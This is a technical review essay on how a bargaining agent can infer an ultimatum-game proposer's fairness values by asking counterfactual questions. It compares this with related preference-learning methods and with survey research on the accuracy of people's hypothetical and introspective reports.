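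A could also give B's answer while calm, if she learns less from a rejection than the model assumes. In the model, *N* falls from 800 to 550. If her own idea of the norm would have fallen only to 675, she answers 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 675 = 587.5, the same as B. The number alone is not enough to tell whether she is B, an angry A or an A who is slow to change her mind. Her reasons might help. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, later estimated people's value preferences from written reasons as well as choices.

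The simulated proposers seem to learn more from replies than people do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues chose settings that brought the simulation as close as possible to real play in rounds 1 and 10, but the average simulated demand still rose from 558 to 647, while the average for people rose only from 562 to 584. Simulated responders accepted somewhat more often than real ones, which may account for part of the gap. A rule that sets *N* to 800 after one acceptance of 600 is also a likely cause.

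*Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game* (Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky, 2015) provides more direct evidence about what a rejection changes. Thirty-four students proposed divisions of 50 shekels, about $14, in five rounds with changing, anonymous responders. After each offer, they stated the smallest amount they thought the responder would accept. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offers by an average of 5 to 16 percent of the sum, depending on the round, and after an acceptance they lowered them by 3 to 8 percent. Yet a rejection had no significant effect on the stated minimum.

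The size of the effect on offers is uncertain. Responders mostly reject low offers, and a proposer who has made an unusually low offer is likely to make a higher one next time even if the low one is accepted. When Azar and colleagues controlled for the previous offer, offers were about 6 percent of the sum higher after a rejection than after an acceptance, with a p-value of 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Only 21 of the 136 offers in that analysis followed a rejection.

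Azar and colleagues suggest that a rejection may leave proposers' estimate of the average responder unchanged but convince them that responders vary more than they had thought. A proposer would then offer more to be safe. The model does not represent this caution separately, so the agent would treat it as attention to the norm and underestimate *w*. The stated minimum is not quite the same as *N*, however, because a proposer could come to see 600 as an abnormally high demand and still think that most responders would accept it.

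Fear of refusal causes a larger error with the selfish proposer described earlier, who demands 500 only because she doubts that responders will accept 600. After an acceptance, which puts *N* at 750, she demands 500 again. The formula gives that demand only if *V* is 500 and *w* is 1, so the agent infers that she is fair-minded and ignores the norm. If the agent asks what she would have demanded after a rejection, and she says 500 because she would have attributed the rejection to one unusual responder, her answer fits the mistaken description perfectly.

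Other answers do not fit any permitted combination of *V* and *w*, and the agent should treat them as a sign that something is wrong. The proposer in the first example demanded 500 after a responder rejected her demand for 600. *N* was 550, so the model again allows only a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 1, and it predicts that she would also have demanded 500 after an acceptance. If she answers 650 instead, the two equations give a *w* of 0.4 and a *V* of 425, which is lower than the model permits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' agent would then choose the permitted combination with the smallest average error, which is a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5, the same as person A's. These values match her answer exactly but predict a demand of 525 after the rejection, when she actually demanded 500. An agent that did not check the size of the error would accept them as hers.

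## Choosing which past reply to change

An agent that has watched ten rounds can ask about any of the ten replies, but it would learn nothing from some of those questions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have the agent first calculate what *N* would be under each question, then ask the one whose *N* is farthest from the values it has already seen.

Before asking anything, the agent tries to explain the demands it has observed. It tests every *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 with every balance of wealth and fairness that could affect a demand, and for each combination calculates what the proposer would have demanded in each round. It keeps the combination whose predictions are closest, on average, to her actual demands. If several combinations tie, the case is ambiguous and the agent starts asking questions.

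The researchers count 19,392 combinations in this search, which is further evidence that the simulation used the corrected utility formula. In steps of 0.01, the corrected formula's range for wealth minus fairness starts at −0.12 and gives exactly 19,392 combinations, while the printed range starts at −0.15 and would give 19,695. The different starting points matter because −0.15, −0.14, −0.13 and −0.12 all lead to a *V* of 500, so an agent that tried all four could never reach a single solution for a proposer with that *V*.

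### How the agent picks a round

Suppose again that the responder accepts 600 in round 1, which puts *N* at 800, and the proposer demands 650 in round 2. This time the responder rejects the 650, and *N* falls to 625. The proposer could still be person A (*V* = 500, *w* = 0.5) or person B (*V* = 600, *w* = 0.75). The agent changes one reply at a time and recalculates *N*.

| Changed reply | Accepted demands | Rejected demands | *N* | Distance from the nearest *N* so far |
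|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 600 rejected | none | 600, 650 | 550 | 75 |
| Round 2: 650 accepted | 600, 650 | none | 825 | 25 |

The agent asks about round 1, because 550 is farther from anything it has seen. A would answer 525 and B would answer 588. The agent adds the answer to its records as if it came from another round and searches all the combinations again. It stops when one solution remains, or when it has asked one question for each round it watched.

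This calculation holds the rest of the game fixed, so the agent works with a history in which responders rejected both 600 and 650. But the proposer demanded 650 because the responder had accepted 600, and after a rejection A would have demanded only 525 in round 2. This mismatch does no harm here, since only the lowest rejected demand affects *N*, but it might in a longer game.

The printed pseudocode adds the changed demand to the opposite list but never removes it from its original list. Followed literally, it would count 600 as both accepted and rejected, making *N* 600 instead of 550. For the question about round 2, *N* would be 650 instead of 825. This does not match the situation the question describes, and the published results do not show which version the researchers ran.

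The agent's choice of questions can get worse as the game goes on. If responders have accepted 500 and 550 and rejected 650 and 700, *N* is 600. Changing either acceptance gives an *N* of 525, and changing either rejection gives 675, so the four possible questions produce only two new values of *N*. Changing both rejections would raise *N* to 850, but the agent can change only one reply per question.

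### Extra rounds with the agent as responder

The rival method keeps asking for the proposer's next demand, with the agent as responder. The agent chooses its replies to move *N*. It rejects a demand lower than any rejected so far, and otherwise accepts a demand higher than any accepted so far. These rounds are a side game, and in the simulation they do not affect how the proposer plays afterward.

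In the example, the first extra demand would already distinguish A, who demands 563, from B, who demands 606. Distinguishing closer explanations requires more variation in *N*, which extra rounds can be slow to supply. Suppose the proposer is A. The agent rejects her demand of 563, *N* falls to 582, and she demands 541. The agent rejects that too, and *N* falls to 571. Two more rejections lower *N* to 568 and then 567, where she repeats her last demand of 534 and *N* stops changing. The four rejections have lowered *N* by 58, whereas two counterfactual questions would have given the agent answers at *N* = 550 and *N* = 825.

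The advantage of extra rounds is that the proposer only has to say what she would do next. The researchers think this may suit real people better and recommend it when the number of interactions does not matter.

### The test on simulated proposers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested both methods in 100 runs of the game, each with 20 rounds. When the agent had watched four rounds or fewer, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted the demands equally well. After that, it found a single solution in 50 to 60 percent of cases, and watching for longer brought little improvement. The table gives the results, with standard deviations, when the agent watched ten rounds before intervening.

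| | Single solution (%) | Extra questions or rounds | Spread of *N* | Spread of wealth minus fairness | Spread of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 57.4 | none | 36.1 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5 | 1.8 | 45.5 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Extra rounds | 86.7 | 8.2 | 42.6 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Counterfactual questions did almost as well as extra rounds with far fewer interactions, an average of 1.8 questions compared with 8.2 extra rounds. The researchers do not say whether these averages include the cases that needed no help. Each question added about 14.5 percentage points to the share of cases with a single solution, and each extra round added about 3.6.

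The paper's text reports that extra rounds produced a single solution in 33.2 percent of the ambiguous cases and counterfactual questions in 27.2 percent. But 42.6 percent of all cases were ambiguous after ten rounds, and the table implies that extra rounds resolved 69 percent of those and counterfactual questions 61 percent. The text's figures make sense only as percentage points of all cases. Even then, they are slightly higher than the table's gains of 29.3 and 26.1 points, perhaps because they are averages over different numbers of watched rounds.

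More evidence suggests that the researchers swapped the settings for *w* and for the difference between wealth and fairness when they published them. Their search for the best settings tried averages for *w* only between 0 and 1, so it could not have returned the published average of −0.6. For the difference between wealth and fairness, they tried averages from −1 to 1. The results also suggest a swap. If *w* really had an average of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14, and the program set negative values to 0, about 70 percent of proposers would have followed the norm completely, and no question could have revealed their *V*.

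The spreads in the table suggest that much of the ambiguity after ten rounds was minor. A spread of 0.021 in the balance of wealth and fairness corresponds to about 5 in *V*, out of 1,000. Even if that figure is an average that includes the unambiguous cases, the spread in the ambiguous ones would be only about 11. A and B, whose *V*s are 100 apart, would usually have been distinguishable by then. The exceptions are proposers with a *w* near 0, whose demands fit almost any *V*. So the rise from 57.4 to 83.5 percent was probably less useful than it sounds, because the agent counted a case as a failure even when the two remaining explanations were nearly identical. The questions should matter more after two or three rounds, when the remaining explanations can be as different as A and B.

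In all of these results, the agent knew the exact formula the proposers used to make decisions and had only to find two numbers. The proposers also calculated their answers from that formula, with the same *V* and *w* as in their actual play, so they could not misremember, guess or lie. The test shows that the agent can usually solve the equations despite rounding, but it doesn't show how well a person would answer.

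### Which question is best when answers contain errors

A real proposer might say she would have demanded 540 when she would actually have demanded 525. Suppose her actual demands and her answers contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. With one demand at an *N* of 800 and one answer at an *N* of 550, the agent's estimate of *w* would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the answer were at an *N* of 825 instead, the standard deviation would be 1.13, which is too large for the estimate to be useful because *w* lies between 0 and 1.

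For more than two demands, statisticians can use an information matrix, which records how strongly the data would respond to small changes in *w* and *V*. If *w* rises slightly, the demand in round *i* changes at a rate of *V* − *N*ᵢ. If *V* rises slightly, the demand changes at a rate of *w*. For *n* demands with equal, independent errors, and leaving out a constant for the size of the errors, the matrix is:

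| | *w* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Σ(*V* − *N*ᵢ)² | *w*Σ(*V* − *N*ᵢ) |
| *V* | *w*Σ(*V* − *N*ᵢ) | *nw*² |

Its determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

*nw*²Σ(*V* − *N*ᵢ)² − *w*²[Σ(*V* − *N*ᵢ)]² = *n*²*w*² × variance of *N*

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible combinations of *w* and *V*, because the region's area is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. If *w* is 0, the determinant is 0 whatever the agent asks.

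The agent cannot choose *w*, but its questions affect the variance of *N*. A new demand increases the product of *n*² and the variance most when its *N* is as far as possible from the average of the earlier ones. The agent in the simulation instead picks the *N* that is farthest from its nearest neighbor. The two rules often agree, but not always. For example, if the agent has demands at *N*s of 800 and 625 and can add one at either 712 or 850, the simulation's rule picks 712, which is 87 from its nearest neighbor, while 850 is only 50 from its own. But 850 would increase the product more, because 712 is almost exactly the average of the earlier two.

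| Question | Distance from the nearest *N* | Variance of *N* | Determinant divided by *w*² | Standard deviation of *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,656 | 30,625 | 0.16 |
| *N* = 712 | 87 | 5,104 | 45,938 | 0.16 |
| *N* = 850 | 50 | 9,306 | 83,750 | 0.12 |

The simulated agent would choose 712, because 850 is only 50 away from 800. But 712 is almost exactly the average of 800 and 625, so an answer at 712 barely improves the estimate of *w*. It only makes the general level of her demands more certain. The question at 850 shrinks the region of plausible combinations by about 40 percent, compared with 18 percent for the question at 712.

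712 would be a poor choice even if answers were free of error. The difference between the demands that two explanations predict is linear in *N*. If it is less than 1 at both 625 and 800, it is less than 1 everywhere between them, and a question at 712 could separate the explanations only if their predictions happened to round to different numbers. The difference may grow beyond 800.

The determinant also helps explain the simulation results. Extra rounds produced slightly more single solutions than counterfactual questions did, because they made up for a narrower spread of *N* with more data. From the averages in the earlier table, *n* times the spread of *N* is 361 for watching alone, 537 with counterfactual questions and 775 with extra rounds, and the share of single solutions rises in the same order.

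The agent's 97 percent success rate also depended on being able to set *N* anywhere from 0 to 1,000. The researchers consider a range of 500 to 1,000 more realistic, but halving the range cuts the largest possible variance of *N* to a quarter. With the narrower range, the agent did only slightly better than extra rounds when it had watched six or more rounds, and it fell between the two methods when it had watched fewer.

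However, the variance rule can mislead, because it favors extreme questions on the assumption that demands change linearly with *N*. If people ignore small changes in the norm but react strongly to large ones, this would be hard to detect from answers at the extremes alone, and a question in the middle would help. The rule also assumes that proposers are as accurate about remote situations as about familiar ones.

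### Expected information gain

Expected information gain can account for such differences in accuracy. The agent gives each explanation a probability and measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit when two explanations are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The gain from a question is the agent's current entropy minus its average entropy after hearing the answer.

If A and B are equally likely and errors again have a standard deviation of 20, asking about round 1, with an *N* of 550, has an expected gain of about 0.79 bits. Asking about round 2, with an *N* of 825, has an expected gain of about 0.02 bits, because A and B would give nearly the same answer. At an *N* of 800, where both demand 650, the gain is zero.

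The gain also equals the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty it would still have, on average, if it knew which explanation was right. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses this form for robots that learn what people want. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty, so a good question is one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. In the bargaining example, if imagining a rejection in round 1 were so hard that the proposer's errors had a standard deviation of 60, the gain from that question would drop from 0.79 to about 0.17 bits.

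Earlier work on robots used a different measure. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns how people would like a car to drive. Many people cannot demonstrate an aggressive driving maneuver or steer a robot arm with many joints, and they find it hard to give such movements a numerical score. So the program shows them two movements and asks which they prefer. It represents a person's preferences as a set of weights on features of the movement. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, and the program picks the comparison expected to remove the largest volume of them. According to *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), it does this by maximizing the smaller of the two volumes that the possible answers would remove, so it learns a good deal whichever movement the person prefers.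 In simulated driving, the 2017 method reached the right weights faster than methods that did not choose or create their questions this way.

Volume removal can rate a question highly even when the answer would teach the program nothing. When two movements are almost identical, the model predicts an even chance of either answer whatever the person's weights are. Either answer then halves the score of every set of weights, which counts as removing half the volume but leaves their relative plausibility unchanged. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared volume removal with information gain in simulations and with real users, who judged simulated movements and those of a physical robot. Volume removal produced several pairs that users could not tell apart, and information gain avoided this. In the simulations, information gain also led to fewer wrong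 answers, especially early on, and so to faster learning. Letting users answer "about equal" helped volume removal a lot, but information gain still learned faster.

To compare two movements, a person only has to pick one, whereas a counterfactual preference query asks her to suppose that something in the past was different. But her choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while the demand she gives in answer to a counterfactual query is a number, which can rule out many explanations at once if it is accurate.

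### Learning only what affects later decisions

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the proposer as equally worth removing, but an agent that will bargain for her may not need to remove all of it. If the agent will deal only with people among whom *N* is about 800, it can demand 650 without finding out whether she is A or B, but it does need to find out if it will deal with people who expect an even split. This distinction doesn't matter for the agent in the simulation, because it keeps asking until one solution is left or it runs out of questions.

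The ideal measure here is the value of information, which is how much better the agent would perform once it knew the answer. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trace the concept to Savage's 1954 book. It is usually too hard to calculate, so their method, ReQueST, relies on simpler goals. It invents behavior for an agent, such as a route past a hazard, and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of behavior:

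- behavior whose labels the program is least sure about
- behavior the program considers very good, in case it is mistaken
- behavior the program considers very bad, so that it has enough unsafe examples to learn from
- behavior unlike anything the user has already labeled

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train away from several people and toward one, to explain why invented situations are needed. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to cause harm by acting will make the same choice if the other track is empty or has more people on it. They choose differently only in the rare case where the other track has fewer people, but at least one. Similarly, A and B can't be told apart at an *N* of 800, so the agent has to create a different situation.

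In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The comparison methods recognized none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. However, all the users were simulated, as in the ultimatum game study. Reddy and colleagues also limit how strange the invented behavior may be, because otherwise a user might not understand it.

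In ReQueST, the user judges what an artificial agent might do. A counterfactual preference query changes only what another person did, and the proposer says what she herself would have done in response. A proposer who dislikes greedy demands in others but makes them herself could give very different answers to the two kinds of question.

### Changing the environment

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) change the situation and then watch how the person acts. In their maze experiment, a simulated expert heads for the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert goes to the same goal every time, so its behavior never reveals the other two. The learner therefore moves obstacles between rounds.

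To choose a maze, the learner considers all the goals and hazards that still seem possible. For each maze, it finds the plan that would do best on average and calculates how far that plan would fall short of the best plan for an agent that knew the actual goals and hazards. It picks the maze with the largest expected shortfall, known as Bayesian regret. This avoids using demonstrations to learn about parts of the maze that would never affect anyone's route.

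After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had found all three goals and all the lava strips. With a fixed maze or random mazes, it did not find all the goals. Some of the random mazes had no route to a goal, so the expert's behavior in them revealed nothing.

The advantage over random choice was less consistent in harder tasks with continuous movement. Kleine Buening and colleagues scored the learned goals in new environments on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert performance. Goals learned from designed environments scored 71 in a continuous maze and 69 with a simulated swimmer, while those learned from random environments scored 53 in both tasks. Designed environments led to slightly lower scores than random ones with a simulated hopping robot (52 against 56) and a running one (35 against 40), but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.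 A single fixed environment did worse than designed ones in all four tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from varying the environments, and careful selection adds to it only in some tasks.

Varying the sum or the price of equality in the ultimatum game is environment design of this kind. It produces actual decisions in new games, whereas a counterfactual preference query keeps the same game and changes one past reply.

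*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teaching robots that combines designed environments with questions. The robot draws several possible sets of preferences from its current beliefs and picks the ones that differ most. For each set, it plans the path that would be best if those preferences were the true ones. It calculates the expected information gain for every pair of paths and keeps the best pair. It repeats this in many imagined environments, for example with grass in place of asphalt, and then shows a person the most informative pair.

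With ten simulated users for each task, the correlation between true and learned preferences reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 for making deliveries through a street network. Removing either the hypothetical preferences or the search over environments made learning slower or less accurate.

Tung and colleagues also tested CRED on 25 people, who answered six questions per task with CRED and with each of two alternatives. One alternative showed random paths in random environments, and the other planned paths based on the robot's current best guess. The table gives the median results.

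| | CRED | Random paths and environments | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The difference in accuracy between CRED and random paths in the table task was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Random paths did well in the delivery simulation, outperforming some of the more careful methods, but people found them harder to interpret. Simulated users can answer any question with equal ease, so a simulation can make confusing questions look better than they are. This could also be true of the counterfactual questions in the ultimatum game.

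In the CRED study, though, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that there would be a correct result to compare with. The study shows that people can convey an assigned preference in six answers. It is harder to test whether CRED would recover people's own preferences, because nobody would know the right answer.

CRED and the counterfactual preference query both use hypotheticals, but different parties have to imagine them. In CRED, the robot supposes that a person has certain preferences, and the person only compares two paths on a screen. In the query, the proposer has to imagine that a responder gave a different reply, while the agent does the calculations. CRED can also generate any environment its designers allow, whereas the agent in the ultimatum game is limited to the replies that responders gave.

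## What the person is asked to imagine, and whether they can report it

Once the agent has picked a past reply to change, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have it ask what the proposer's "next demand" would be if her opponent had accepted the proposal instead of rejecting it, or the reverse. Suppose she has played ten rounds and the question is about round 3. "Next" could mean round 4 or round 11, which she is about to play. If it means round 11, she also has to decide whether to leave rounds 4 to 10 as they happened, although she made those demands after a different reply, or to imagine playing them again.

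The simulated agent's question refers to round 11, and the agent recalculates *N* with the other rounds unchanged. The simulated proposer does the same calculation, so the two can't misunderstand each other. A real proposer never sees the calculation and has to guess what the question means.

### Keeping the later rounds or replaying them

Person A again has a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5. She demands 560 in round 1 and 640 in round 2, and the responders accept both. In round 3 she demands 660 and the responder rejects it, so *N* falls to 650. She demands 575 in rounds 4 to 10, and every responder accepts. *N* stays at 650 because an earlier responder had accepted more than 575.

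The agent asks what she would demand if the responder in round 3 had accepted the 660. Her answer depends on how she understands the question.

| What A imagines | *N* | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Round 4, straight after the acceptance | 830 | 665 |
| Round 11, with rounds 4 to 10 as they happened | 830 | 665 |
| Round 11, after replaying rounds 4 to 10 with no rejections | about 833 | 667 |
| Round 11, after replaying them with a rejection in round 4 only | 662.5 | 581 |

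In the second row, A has to imagine that a responder accepted 660 and that she then dropped to 575 for seven rounds, which she would never have done.

The last row is the one that misleads the agent, which assumes an *N* of 830 whatever she has in mind. Her answer of 581 is only 6 more than her latest actual demand, but under the agent's assumption *N* has risen by 180. From those two demands it would calculate a *w* of 0.97 and a *V* of about 572, and conclude that she hardly cares what others expect. Her earlier demands of 640 and 660 don't fit that conclusion, so the agent could at least detect a problem here. If *N* had barely changed during the game, her earlier demands would not reveal the problem.

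A proposer who replays the rounds will probably imagine at least one rejection. If each of the seven responders had an even chance of accepting a demand of about 665, the chance that all of them would accept would be less than 1 percent.

The first two rows agree only because no responder rejected anything after round 3. If the responder in round 8 had rejected 575, keeping the later rounds would make the highest accepted demand 660 and the lowest rejected demand 575. *N* would then be 617.5, and A would answer 559. Her answer for round 4 would still be 665.

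### Three clearer wordings

The agent could avoid the confusion by describing the imagined situation in full. For round 4, it could say:

"Go back to the end of round 3. Rounds 1 and 2 went as they did, but the responder has just accepted your 660. You are about to meet a new responder. How much do you demand?"

To keep the later rounds, as the simulated agent does, it could show her the record and say:

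"These are your ten demands and the replies, with one reply changed. In round 3, the responder accepted your 660. Suppose this is what you have seen. How much do you demand in round 11?"

And to have her replay them:

"Suppose the responder in round 3 had accepted your demand for 660 and you had kept playing. Which of your later demands do you think responders would have rejected, and how much would you be demanding by round 11?"

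The round 4 wording looks best because it describes a history that could have happened, and the agent can calculate *N* from three replies. The second wording fits the published algorithm and requires her to remember less, but she has to accept a record in which her behavior makes no sense. With the third, she has to invent most of a game, and the agent can calculate *N* only if she reports all the demands and replies she imagined.

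Even the round 4 wording has a drawback, since she has to set aside seven rounds of experience. She may instead answer as she would after round 10, having seen responders repeatedly accept 575. In the model this makes no difference, because those acceptances don't affect *N* and her *V* and *w* never change. A real proposer may have grown used to 575 and find it hard to believe that she would ever have asked for 665. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect people to have trouble recalling the norm as it stood at a particular moment, and they suggest testing the idea in a laboratory or with better models of memory. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) cites several long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If proposers do the same, their answers about round 4 will be biased toward what they would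 demand now.

Her present view may be more useful to an agent that is about to bargain on her behalf. But then the agent should ask for it openly, using the second wording, and not combine an answer from round 11 with an *N* from round 4.

### What she infers about the responder

A proposer who imagines an acceptance has to imagine some reason for it. The imagined responder might be more generous than the real one, or the same person in a better mood, or responders in general might be more willing to accept than she thought. Only the last of these gives her much reason to demand more from the next responder, who is a stranger. The phrase "your opponent" in the original question could also suggest one continuing opponent, in which case she would learn from an acceptance about someone she was going to face again.

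She also remembers the real rejection, which may make it hard to treat an acceptance of 660 as normal, so she may imagine it as luck. Suppose the real rejection keeps half its influence, and *N* in her mind rises only to 740. She then answers 620. The agent, which assumes 830, calculates a *w* of 0.75 and a *V* of 550, when the true values are 0.5 and 500.

The query works by changing her idea of what people expect, so it would be useless if the agent told her to learn nothing from the reply, for example by saying that the acceptance was a fluke or that responders are otherwise exactly as she has found them. The agent could instead ask her to take the acceptance as she would have at the time. That at least tells her which attitude to adopt, though she may not manage it.

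### One number, a range or probabilities

Even a carefully worded question leaves things out. A proposer in round 4 would have known how tired she was and how the last rejection felt, but she may not know these things when she looks back. In *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios* (1999), Manski argued that hypothetical scenarios generally give people less information than they would have if they actually faced the choice, so they can be unsure what they would do. He recommended asking for the probability of each choice instead of a single prediction.

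A single prediction, such as a yes-or-no answer, leaves out how uncertain the person is. Suppose 100 proposers each think there is a 60 percent chance that they would have demanded more than 600. All 100 may say yes if they have to answer yes or no, but if their probabilities are right, only about 60 of them would have demanded that much.

A single number has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent asks A what she would have demanded in round 5, and she thinks there was an even chance that the round 4 responder would have rejected 665. She would have demanded 581 after a rejection and 666 after an acceptance. She might report either figure, or their average, 624, which she would not have demanded in either case. The agent cannot tell which kind of number she gave.

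She could give a range instead. If she says that in round 4 she would have demanded "between 645 and 685", the agent can work out the *w* and *V* that demands in that range imply. At 645, her *w* would be 0.61 and her *V* about 527. At 665, they would be 0.5 and 500. Anything above 665 would require a *V* below 500, which the model does not allow, so the agent can conclude only that her *w* is between 0.5 and 0.61. This is less satisfying than a single solution, but it doesn't claim more precision than her answer supports. However, people mean different things by a range. One proposer may intend it to cover every demand she can imagine making, and another only the likely ones.

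Probabilities are more precise. For round 5, the agent could ask for the percent chance that she would have demanded at least 600, and then at least 650. If she says 50 both times, it learns that she had two separate demands in mind, one below 600 and one of at least 650. But this takes at least two questions instead of one, and the main attraction of the counterfactual method was that it needed so few. The answers also depend on the phrasing, as they did with the Dutch proposers described earlier. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for one number, then ask how sure she is that her demand would have been within, say, 25 of it. The agent could give less weight to answers she doubts.

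### How well people guess their other answers

All of this assumes that she has some idea of what she would have done. The closest test comes from opinion surveys, where pollsters often ask whether a piece of news has changed people's minds. Before a Senate election in Alabama in 2017, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Graham and Coppock doubt that the allegations won him support, and think that many of these voters were saying that they supported him anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people answer the question they would like to answer instead of the one they were asked.

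Graham and Coppock propose asking people for two opinions instead of asking how their opinion changed. People first say how much they support the candidate, then how they would have answered if they had not known about the allegations, and the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. A counterfactual preference query is very similar. It asks what the person would have demanded, and the agent compares that with the actual demand. An agent that asked "Would you have demanded more or less?" would repeat the pollsters' mistake of asking people to report the change themselves.

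To find out how accurate such answers are, Graham and Coppock needed to know the real effect of the information. They chose ten pieces of information that most people were unlikely to have seen, such as an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. They randomly assigned Americans in online surveys to read the information or not. The difference between the groups' average opinions is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Then they asked everyone for a second answer. People who had read the accusation were asked to answer as if they had not, while people who had not read it were shown it and answered again. Other people got the pollsters' usual question. The table gives the results for Cornish, with effects on a seven-point scale of support.

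| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Usual question: "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Usual question: "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
| Effect in the experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |
| Effect according to people's two answers | −0.49 | −1.07 |

In the experiment, the accusation turned Republicans sharply against Cornish but hardly changed Democrats' opinion of him, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. Answers to the usual question suggested the opposite, that it hurt him among Democrats and made little difference to Republicans. The two-answer method correctly showed a larger change among Republicans, but Democrats still reported a change that had not happened, and Republicans reported only about half of their actual change.

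With ten pieces of information and two parties, Graham and Coppock could make 20 such comparisons. The usual question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. In two of those three, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one could be distinguished from zero. In the third, the Democrats' answers about Cornish showed a clear effect where the experiment found none. The published article reports all three as indistinguishable from zero, which *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects.

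In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the effect people reported differed significantly from the one in the experiment. They may also have been wrong in some of the other 14. Eight of the ten pieces of information came from a survey of only 417 people, split by party and by question, so the experiment's estimates were too rough to rule out sizable errors. Half of the people in the comparison also had an easier task than the proposer, who has to set aside a reply she has already seen. They read the new information and answered again, so they did not have to imagine not knowing something they knew.

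Graham and Coppock emphasize that the answers measure what people believe about the effects of information, and are not an unbiased measure of how it affects each person. Pollsters may find those beliefs interesting in themselves, but the agent needs the true effect on one person. The comparisons with the experiment are between averages, in which one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. If A reported only half of the change in her demand, as the Republicans did on average, she would answer 620 instead of 665, and the agent would again take her for someone with a *w* of 0.75. The agent could not correct for this by doubling every reported change, because the Democrats erred in the other direction.

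Many people also answer that nothing would have been different. In late 2019, Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump, and how they would have answered if they had not known that he withheld military aid from Ukraine while pressing its president to investigate the Biden family. Seventy-two percent gave the same answer to both questions. They may have been right, since most people already had firm views of Trump. But someone who finds the exercise tiresome or wants to seem consistent will also give the same answer. In the bargaining model, a proposer who repeats her actual demand gets a *w* of 1, the value for people who ignore the norm, so the agent would wrongly treat a lack of effort as evidence that she ignores it.

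Asking for two opinions does not completely prevent people from answering a different question. Before a New York jury convicted Trump in May 2024, about 10 percent of his supporters in a YouGov panel said they would not vote for him if he were convicted. After the verdict, this group's support did not fall any further relative to that of his other supporters. They had been less reliable supporters for months, and their answers seem to have reflected this more than any effect of a conviction. A proposer who says she would have lowered her demand a lot after a rejection may likewise be saying that she is reasonable.

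### Asking for the weights directly

With a counterfactual preference query, the proposer doesn't have to explain her motives. But if people can report how much weight they give different considerations, the agent might do better to ask for *w* directly.

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their choices and mostly make up plausible explanations afterward. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, which varied on nine features, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much weight they had given each feature. For each person, the researchers correlated these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The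 average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people in the studies of homes had gone by a single feature and only had to name it. Without such people, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, which is still far better than chance. The participants might also have worked out their weights by remembering their choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing that participant's weights correctly. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some inside knowledge. The participants were also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists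 had predicted.

People were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Those who had used a particular shortcut, such as considering only the most important feature, were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not. Only 40 percent of participants had weighed all the features and added up the results, the method older studies had assumed everyone used. Morris and colleagues think this is one reason those studies found so little self-knowledge. If researchers fit the wrong model to someone's choices, her honest report will look like a mistake. The same could happen to a proposer whose demands do not follow the formula with *V* and *w*.

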